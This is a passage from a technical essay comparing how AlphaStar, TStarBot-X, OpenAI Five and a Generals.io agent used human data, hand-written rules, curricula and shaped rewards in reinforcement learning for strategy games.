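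Match results between agents suggest that most of the variety came from the exploiters. DeepMind counted rock-paper-scissors cycles with win rates of at least 70% and found around 3,000,000 that included at least one exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. The newer main agents consistently beat the older ones, so they improved without cycling.

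The exploiters probably trained without the pseudo-rewards, and many were repeatedly reset to the imitation network. If so, much of the league's variety came from these resets to human play rather than from z. z could still have helped the main agents, which were never reset and needed another way to maintain a range of strategies.

The 17 agents with fixed strategies show more directly what z could do. DeepMind played each of them against the main agents in sets of 160 games and counted a strategy as beaten if the main agent won more than 80. The share of beaten strategies rose steadily for all three races. (The paper's caption describes the share the other way round, as agents that beat the main agents, but the axis label and the main text agree that the main agents improved.)

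The main agents had never played these 17 opponents, but they had practised sampled human plans and played against copies of themselves that did the same. The test is therefore a good measure of how well they handled known human strategies, but a weaker measure of how well they would handle new ones.

The limit on AlphaStar's speed may also have encouraged variety. When the agent was allowed twice as many actions, its rating in the small experiment fell from 1,540 to 1,411, and with no limit it fell to 1,392. The loss is about as large as the gain from z. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a faster agent may refine its control of units instead of learning diverse strategies, but they did not test this explanation.

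### Habits against human players

AlphaStar could select any set of its units, wherever they were, while people save a few selections as "control groups" and recall them with a key. It could also aim at places outside its camera view more precisely than people can. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the agent did not seem to exploit these abilities, "because of the human prior", meaning the habits it had picked up from human games.

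TLO, a professional player who advised DeepMind and is one of the paper's authors, judged AlphaStar's unit control excellent but not superhuman. He did not attribute this to human data, but that explanation is plausible because the KL penalty applies to every kind of action, including how the agent selects and moves its units. The limit on actions could also have had this effect. DeepMind could have tested the role of human data by comparing how much agents with and without the KL penalty used unusual unit selections.

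Other professionals found the agent's strategies less human. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, who also advised the team, described "strategies and a style that are entirely its own" and credited the league for them. MaNa was pleased that it developed strategies unlike those of human players, though he could still spot weaknesses. DeepMind published both comments in its own announcement, so they are not a neutral sample, but they suggest that AlphaStar did not simply copy the players it learned from.

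In July 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously on the European server, and players began sharing recordings of opponents they suspected were the agent. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) collects the oddities they noticed. The suspected agent never used control groups, which skilled players always use. It sometimes blocked the exit from its own base with buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a well-placed enemy, or kept repeating a tactic that wasn't working.

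Players were not told which accounts were AlphaStar, but some evidently guessed right, and DeepMind stopped its midpoint test early because the agent's anonymity was compromised after 50 games. Korzekwa wrote before DeepMind published its results, so it is unclear which version of the agent his examples come from.

Imitation probably did not cause most of these mistakes, since skilled people almost never make them. The failure to change tactics may be partly due to z, because an agent with an active pseudo-reward earned more reward in training by sticking to a plan sampled before the game began, whatever its opponent did. But in January 2019, MaNa had beaten a prototype by exploiting a similar rigidity, and DeepMind's description of that generation of agents does not mention z. The weakness therefore seems to have a broader cause, such as the limited range of opponents in self-play.

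AlphaStar's strange habit of holding on in lost games fits the reward for winning better than it fits human data. In a game that the commentator Lowko had clearly won, his opponent lifted its buildings into the air, which Terran players can do to put them out of reach of ground units. A player loses only when all their buildings are gone. AlphaStar's result was undiscounted and a draw was worth more than a loss, so holding on did not reduce an agent's reward.

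### TStarBot-X: when z loses its influence

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) ran the most detailed test of z outside DeepMind. In *TStarBot-X*, they rebuilt AlphaStar's methods at Tencent with much less computing power, processing training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed and generating it at about a seventieth. Their agent played only Zerg against Zerg, on the Kairos Junction map, and began by imitating 309,571 replays.

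Han and colleagues kept z almost unchanged. Their version includes where the player built each item in the build order. They used four pseudo-rewards, for the build order, units, effects and upgrades, and each was active 25% of the time, as in AlphaStar. Only the main agent received pseudo-rewards, while the exploiters learned from wins and losses. The KL penalty applied only in the first four minutes of a game.

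This did not preserve variety in a league like AlphaStar's. In several repetitions, the main agent settled within a few days on an early attack with either Zerglings or Roaches, both basic ground units. In a five-day run, nearly all the agents in the league mainly built the same five unit types, and the other types gradually disappeared.

Han and colleagues also measured the edit distance between the build order in z and the one the agent executed. It fell during imitation, as expected, but rose again during reinforcement learning, although both the pseudo-reward and the KL penalty discouraged this. By then, changing z had little effect on which strategy the main agent chose.

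Han and colleagues then kept the pseudo-rewards on all the time. Over two days of training, the agent's build orders stopped drifting from the human ones, but its strength improved much more slowly, both against its own past versions and against the built-in bots. The run also used a different mix of opponents, without pure self-play, so the pseudo-rewards may not explain the whole slowdown. They went back to using the pseudo-rewards 25% of the time.

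This is the clearest published sign of a drawback to following human plans. A pseudo-reward strong enough to hold the agent to its plan also made it slower to find better play, while under a weaker one z lost its influence. DeepMind's 140-point gain came from a setting in which each pseudo-reward was off three-quarters of the time, so the two results are compatible.

Han and colleagues restored variety by adding human knowledge to other parts of training. They divided replays into six groups by unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an attack with workers, and trained a separate imitation network on each group. Some exploiters started from these specialist networks. Han and colleagues also wrote rules for critical moments and trained the main agent to follow them. One rule was to upgrade the base after seeing signs of enemy Mutalisks, because the units that counter them require that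 upgrade.

In a five-day comparison using equal computing power, the new league built a much wider range of units and buildings than the copy of AlphaStar's league. The main agent also varied its responses to opponents without any plan in z, building many Hydralisks against Mutalisks and more Overseers against Lurkers, which attack from underground. After 57 days of training, it won 35 of 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players. With less computing power to discover strategies, the team needed more designer knowledge. Its rules resemble OpenAI's hand-designed guidance more than DeepMind's statistics.

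Han and colleagues at Tencent wondered whether AlphaStar's main agents had also stopped following z. The ladder games can't answer that directly, because the agents weren't given a z when they played people, but the games do show how varied the agents were by default. When the team counted the units in AlphaStar's published games, they found that its Zerg agent had built only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens against other Zerg players. It built a few other units against Terran and Protoss.

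This narrow style may have been effective. In the final test, the Zerg agent won five of its six games against Zerg, and its estimated rating of 6,500 against Zerg was far above its ratings against the other two races. But six games is a very small sample, and Han and colleagues caution that the replays may not represent how the agent played in training. They suggest that Zerg mirror matches may not require much variety, or that other strategies may be hard to discover in them, and that training against all three races probably made AlphaStar more diverse.

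### Other StarCraft II agents

Smaller projects provide little evidence about z but some about the KL penalty. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) tried three ways of keeping reinforcement learning stable. One was to keep training the network on human replays while it learned from its own games. The agents received several kinds of reward, the largest for the game's result. One of the three agents developed the most unusual strategy, which the paper tentatively attributes to the lack of a KL penalty. That agrees with DeepMind's account of the penalty as a pull towards human play, but it is only one observation.

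Han and colleagues also mention a Terran agent that won some exhibition games against professionals. It used methods like AlphaStar's, but with a modified network and three main agents in its league. They note that these changes had not been thoroughly assessed.

The quality of imitation depends on how designers weight the data. Han and colleagues found that a network trained on unweighted replays beat the elite bot in 68% of games. The win rate rose to 85% when they reduced the weight of waiting and of the game's all-purpose "smart" command, which people use constantly, and raised the weight of rare actions by up to ten times. Many of the actions that distinguish one strategy from another are rare, so a network that learns rare actions poorly starts reinforcement learning with fewer strategies, whatever reward it then receives.

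## Other built-in knowledge, and agents trained with less of it

Han and colleagues wrote rules for their StarCraft agent because they had little computing power. OpenAI also wrote rules for its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, although it had far more computing power. The reward list was only one of the ways OpenAI built human knowledge of the game into the agent.

### Decisions that stayed with hand-written programs

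OpenAI Five's network chose how its heroes moved, fought and used their abilities. Hand-written programs made four other kinds of decision until the end of the project:

| Decision | Rule in matches | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Which ability to improve when a hero gains a level | A fixed order for each hero | Random changes to the order |
| What to buy | A fixed list of lasting items for each hero, plus a standing stock of healing and other single-use items until a certain time | Random additions, removals and swaps |
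| Which items to carry ready for use | Roughly the six most valuable, with up to three more in a backpack | None reported |
| Where to send the courier | A simple set of states and rules | None reported |

The purchasing program also chose which heroes bought items that serve the whole team, such as wards. In human teams, the poorest heroes usually buy them. OpenAI's program did the same, using the network's prediction of how each hero's wealth would rank within the team at the end of the game.

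Berner and colleagues say that most of these programs remain from the start of the project, when the network controlled only a few actions. The team gave the network control of more actions over time. Each handover raised the skill the agent could eventually reach, but it took engineering time and could destabilize training, as it did with buybacks. The team believed that the agent would play better without the remaining programs, but never tested this because the agent was already beating the best human players.

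I expect the programs helped most early in training, when an untrained agent would have wasted its gold. At champion level they were probably a handicap, since strong human players choose items to counter particular opponents and a fixed list can't.

The item lists came from people. Berner and colleagues thank Michael Cohen, known as Tortedelini, for "Dota 2 guides and builds", and they call their standard lists "carefully crafted".

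### Action filters and prepared observations

Before the network chose an action, another set of small programs removed the options that made no sense at that moment. They checked, for example, whether an ability was still recharging or had a valid target nearby. In the games against OG, this left an average of 8.1 kinds of action, out of a maximum of 30.

Most of this is not designer knowledge in the sense used here, because the filters mainly spared the agent from learning things it would soon have found out, such as that a recharging ability does nothing. The choice of outputs needed more understanding of the game. Heroes aim most abilities at units in a fight, but they use teleportation to cross the map, and they do it rarely. With one shared output for choosing targets, the many examples of fighting would have outweighed the few examples of teleporting, so OpenAI gave teleportation its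 own output, and did the same for placing wards.

OpenAI's programs also computed some facts for the network, such as how many creeps were attacking a unit and how many units stood in a line between two heroes. The second number matters for abilities that hit the first unit in their path. A network could learn to calculate both from unit positions, but it would need experience to do so.

### Randomized training games

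OpenAI randomized Roshan's health in training because killing him, like using Banshees in StarCraft, takes a chain of actions that helps only if the agent completes it. If the values were spread evenly between zero and the normal amount, he had less than a tenth of his usual health in one game out of ten, and even a weak team could kill him. Because the network received his maximum health as an input, it could learn to attack a weakened Roshan first and healthier ones as the heroes improved.

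A bonus for attacking Roshan might also have solved the problem, but it would have remained part of the agent's goal afterwards. Changing the training games does not alter the reward, though it still requires designers who know that Roshan is worth killing. OpenAI published no run without this randomization, so how much it helped is unclear. OpenAI did test switching off the lane assignments and found that they helped little.

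OpenAI made other random changes to vary the games, since an agent that keeps seeing the same situations settles more easily on a mediocre strategy. Heroes started with slightly different levels, gold, armor, speed and other attributes. It also drew both teams at random from the hero pool in every game.

Training with random teams also let OpenAI use the network to judge line-ups. At the start of a game, the main thing that varies is which heroes are on each side, so the network's first estimate of its chance of winning measures the strength of the line-up. OpenAI calculated this estimate for all 4,900,896 ways to form two teams from 17 heroes. For official matches, a search program then picked the hero that left the agent best off against the strongest replies. In the first game against the human team OG, OG's first pick raised the agent's estimated chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%.

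No one told the drafting program which heroes were good. Like people, it rated Sniper highly, but it rated Earthshaker lower than people do because OpenAI Five had trouble with the geometry of one of his abilities. Its ratings reflected how well OpenAI Five played each hero, which is what a drafting program needs.

### What people supplied to AlphaStar

DeepMind wrote no purchase lists for AlphaStar, so the network chose every unit and building itself. The human contribution came through the replays, the KL penalty and the designers' choice of what z records. Vinyals and colleagues regard the rest of the method as general. For example, an AlphaStar action is a function with arguments, such as "build" with a worker and a location. Any program with a similar list of commands could use the same scheme.

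Human games also influenced the design of AlphaStar's network. DeepMind selected and tuned the network's components according to how well they performed in imitation learning, which raised the imitation-trained agent's win rate against the elite bot from 7% to 87%. The agent trained without human data presumably used the same network, so human games would have influenced its design too.

DeepMind also consulted professional players and Blizzard about the limits on AlphaStar's speed and view of the map. The agent could carry out at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. Such limits make matches against people fairer but don't give the agent any knowledge of how to play well.

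### How the two teams described each other

Vinyals and colleagues objected that OpenAI Five relied on handcrafted rewards and hard-coded programs, played under simplified rules with a subset of the heroes, and did not limit its view to what a camera would show.

Berner and colleagues acknowledged that their agent received all visible information at once, while a person has to click around the map to collect it, but they didn't believe this distorted the comparison with human players much. In DeepMind's tests, the camera view made AlphaStar weaker, which gives some reason to doubt this. But those tests compared imitation-trained agents in StarCraft, where a player has many more units to watch than in Dota 2.

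OpenAI's reply about hard-coding was that AlphaStar's build orders relied on human statistics. That is a fair point about training, since a build order taken from a replay and an item list taken from a guide both describe what a competent person would buy. In matches, though, AlphaStar played without those statistics (z) and chose its own purchases, while OpenAI Five's heroes still followed their lists. On the other hand, AlphaStar's network was first trained to imitate human players, while OpenAI Five's started from random weights.

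### Did OpenAI Five use human data?

Berner and colleagues state that OpenAI Five learned "without any human gameplay data", but they note a single exception in a footnote. When the training program altered a hero's item list, it drew the new items from the distribution of what that hero usually buys in human games.

The first statement is literally false, but it can be defended because the data were slight. They consisted of purchase frequencies for each hero, and the agent never imitated a human player's moves. In matches, the program went back to its fixed lists, so the agent didn't use the frequencies.

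The counterargument is that purchase frequencies reflect many players' judgement about which items suit a hero. Without them, the randomized games would have contained far more useless combinations, and the agent would have been less prepared for the items that human opponents actually buy. The randomization was meant to provide that preparation, and Berner and colleagues report that the agent coped well with opponents who chose a wide variety of items. But the fixed lists had created much of the need for randomization, because two teams that always bought the same items would never have encountered any others.

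A more serious objection is that people who knew Dota 2 well wrote the reward list, the item lists and the order in which heroes improved their abilities. "No human data" therefore does not mean that the agent worked out the game from its rules. OpenAI can reply that it never claimed this, and that it published the programs and the reward weights in full.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five as using "dense hand-designed rewards" but no human demonstrations. This description is consistent with the footnote, because purchase frequencies are not demonstrations.

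AlphaStar's counterpart trained without human data was weaker than the easiest built-in bot that DeepMind tested. OpenAI never removed the purchase frequencies from OpenAI Five, but doing so would probably have had a much smaller effect. OpenAI Five relied a good deal on human advice but very little on human recordings.

### Generals.io: an agent rewarded only for winning

Straka and colleagues trained their own agent with much less advice to play Generals.io, an online strategy game on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. In the two-player version, each player has a base, called a general, and sees only the cells next to their own territory. The general produces one unit every other turn, and each ordinary cell a player owns produces one every 50 turns. On each turn, a player can move one stack of units to a neighbouring cell. When opposing stacks meet, they cancel out one for one, and the larger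 stack keeps the remainder. A player wins by capturing the opposing general.

The agent received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discount and no human games. It played only against its current self, without the older opponents that OpenAI used or a league like DeepMind's. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it entered the public ranking, where two kinds of bot were already playing:

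| Agent | What people supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human.exe | Everything: each turn, it tries about thirty hand-written plans in a fixed order of priority | The strongest bot that does not learn |
| zero v3 | Expert games to imitate and a shaped reward, followed by self-play among three agents | Among the top 25 players; won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe |
| The 2026 agent | A reward for winning and a series of easier starting positions | First in the ranking; won 13 of 13 games against Human.exe and 22 of 23 against zero v3 |

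Over two months, the 2026 agent won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly rankings. It won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and beat the other top human player 32 to 18. These games are a better test for weaknesses than AlphaStar's 30 final games per race, because the same people could play the unchanged agent repeatedly.

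The agent did need help to get started. On a full-size map, the two generals are at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent that moves at random almost never reaches the opponent's general, so it would rarely see a win to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the generals only 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in five stages, up to 17 to 28 steps. The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that played at random.

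This is the same kind of help as OpenAI's weakened Roshan. Both teams changed the game so that an unskilled agent would sometimes succeed, and both returned to the normal game for real matches. The Generals.io designers also prepared the network's input, including a memory of where the agent had seen castles, mountains and enemy armies.

### What shaping added in Generals.io

Straka and colleagues also ran the comparison that is missing from the published work on AlphaStar, between agents with the same network and training that differed only in whether they had a shaped reward. The extra reward was the change in this score:

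$$\Phi = 0.3\;c\!\left(\frac{\ln(a/a')}{\ln 1.6}\right) + 0.3\;c\!\left(\frac{\ln(l/l')}{\ln 1.3}\right)$$

a and a′ are the two players' total armies, l and l′ are the numbers of cells they own, and c limits values to between −1 and 1. A player who leads by 20% in both army and land has a score of about 0.32, a third of the reward for winning. The player loses this reward if the lead disappears. The score is also zero at the end of the game, so this reward, unlike OpenAI's reward for gold, meets the conditions of Ng and colleagues' theorem and leaves the best play unchanged.

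Four agents trained with the extra reward and four trained without it, on smaller maps of 18 by 18 cells. For the first 1,500 rounds of training, the agents with the extra reward were slightly behind on average. After 24 hours, or about 5,000 rounds, they led by roughly 150 Elo points and won 75% of games against the other four. After 48 hours, they led by about 90 points and won 65%.

The gap varied widely around this average. In two of the four pairs, the agent without shaping had caught up by 48 hours. In the other two, it was still 152 and 219 points behind. Straka and colleagues suspect that the gap would keep narrowing with more training, and their final agent, trained without shaping on about fifteen times as many game turns, became a very strong player. But they did not train an agent with shaping on that scale, which might have been stronger or reached the same level sooner.

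In an earlier experiment that supports the same conclusion, Straka and Schmid trained zero v3 with a shaped reward of the same type, and it won 71.9% of its games against a version without one. They reported that the version without shaping had settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. Shaping that leaves the best play unchanged can still affect which strategy self-play arrives at, as Devlin and Kudenko found in their small two-agent game.

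Straka and colleagues also sped up training with a method that requires no knowledge of the game. In many positions the outcome is already decided, so no move makes much difference. They trained only on the 25% of moves whose results differed most from what the value function had expected, for better or worse, which cut the time for each round of training by about half. In a separate experiment, after 24 hours of training, agents that used data filtered this way were 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of agents that used all their data. That lead is at least as large as the one from shaping over the same time. Nobody has tested how much shaping would add for an agent that already uses the filter, since the reward experiment used all the data.

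### Letting the training process choose the weights

Designers can also pick the events to reward but leave the weights to the training process. Vinyals and colleagues cite an agent that reached human level this way in Capture the Flag, a team mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Several agents trained at the same time and competed with one another while the weights of their pseudo-rewards evolved. Like OpenAI's list, the pseudo-rewards were meant to address the credit assignment problem, but the designers did not have to know how much each event was worth.

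Evolving the weights might have suited OpenAI's list of about twenty, several of which are hard to justify in detail. If the weight for last hits had evolved, the designers would not have needed to get its sign right. But evolution needs many agents to compare, and OpenAI trained one large agent at a time and found it impractical to study even its main settings at full scale. Small runs would have been feasible, but the best weights for a weak agent may not be the best for a strong one, as OpenAI's experience with team spirit suggests.

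A language model could also write the list. This would save the designers work, but the system would still rely on human knowledge, because the model would have learned what matters in Dota 2 from what people have written about the game.

### What carries over to Dota 2 and StarCraft II

The three games differ greatly in size, and so did the resources behind the agents:

| | Generals.io agent | Rerun (Dota 2) | AlphaStar |
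|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a game | About 730 | About 20,000 | Thousands |
| Options per decision | At most 4,761 | 8,000 to 80,000 | About 10^26 |
| Learners on each side | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Hardware | 4 GPUs for 7 days | 1,024 GPUs for up to 55 days | 384 specialized chips (TPUs) for 44 days |

The results in Generals.io make it more plausible that OpenAI's agent without shaped rewards could have improved well beyond the level it reached. In both games, agents learned from wins and losses alone, though more slowly. A game of Generals.io also has 730 decisions, far more than chess or Go, and the agent learned to play it without discounting future rewards.

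A Dota 2 game is 27 times longer than a Generals.io game, and generating experience takes far more computation. Straka and colleagues wrote a simulator that can play over 40 million turns of Generals.io per second on one GPU when the moves are random. OpenAI had to run the real Dota 2 program, at about half its normal speed. A Generals.io team can wait for an agent that learns ten times more slowly without shaping, but the same slowdown would have required OpenAI to use more computation than it did on the whole project. The finding that shaping becomes less important with enough training is therefore of limited use in a game where that much training is impractical.

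The experiments also don't test reward sharing within a team. Straka and colleagues trained only the two-player version, although their simulator supports teams of two. Training an agent that plays alone doesn't require working out which of five heroes deserves credit for a win.

StarCraft II differs from Generals.io mainly in its strategies. Generals.io has a single type of unit and nothing to research. The longest investment Straka and colleagues describe is capturing a neutral castle, which takes 40 to 50 units and then produces one unit every other turn, so the player recovers the units in 80 to 100 turns. An agent can discover this by accident, but it is much less likely to discover the complete Banshee plan, which requires special buildings, research and precise control. Self-play on wins and losses could therefore succeed in Generals.io and still miss whole strategies in StarCraft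 II, a problem that z and the KL penalty address.

The series of easier starting positions may carry over better to StarCraft. DeepMind's agent without human data performed very poorly, but DeepMind does not report giving it any such help. Straka and colleagues say their agent would not have learned effectively either if it had started on full-size maps. A StarCraft agent could begin with the two bases close together, or with an army and a few advanced buildings, and start with less each time it improved. Designers would again be supplying knowledge of the game by choosing which buildings to provide, but they would not need replays.
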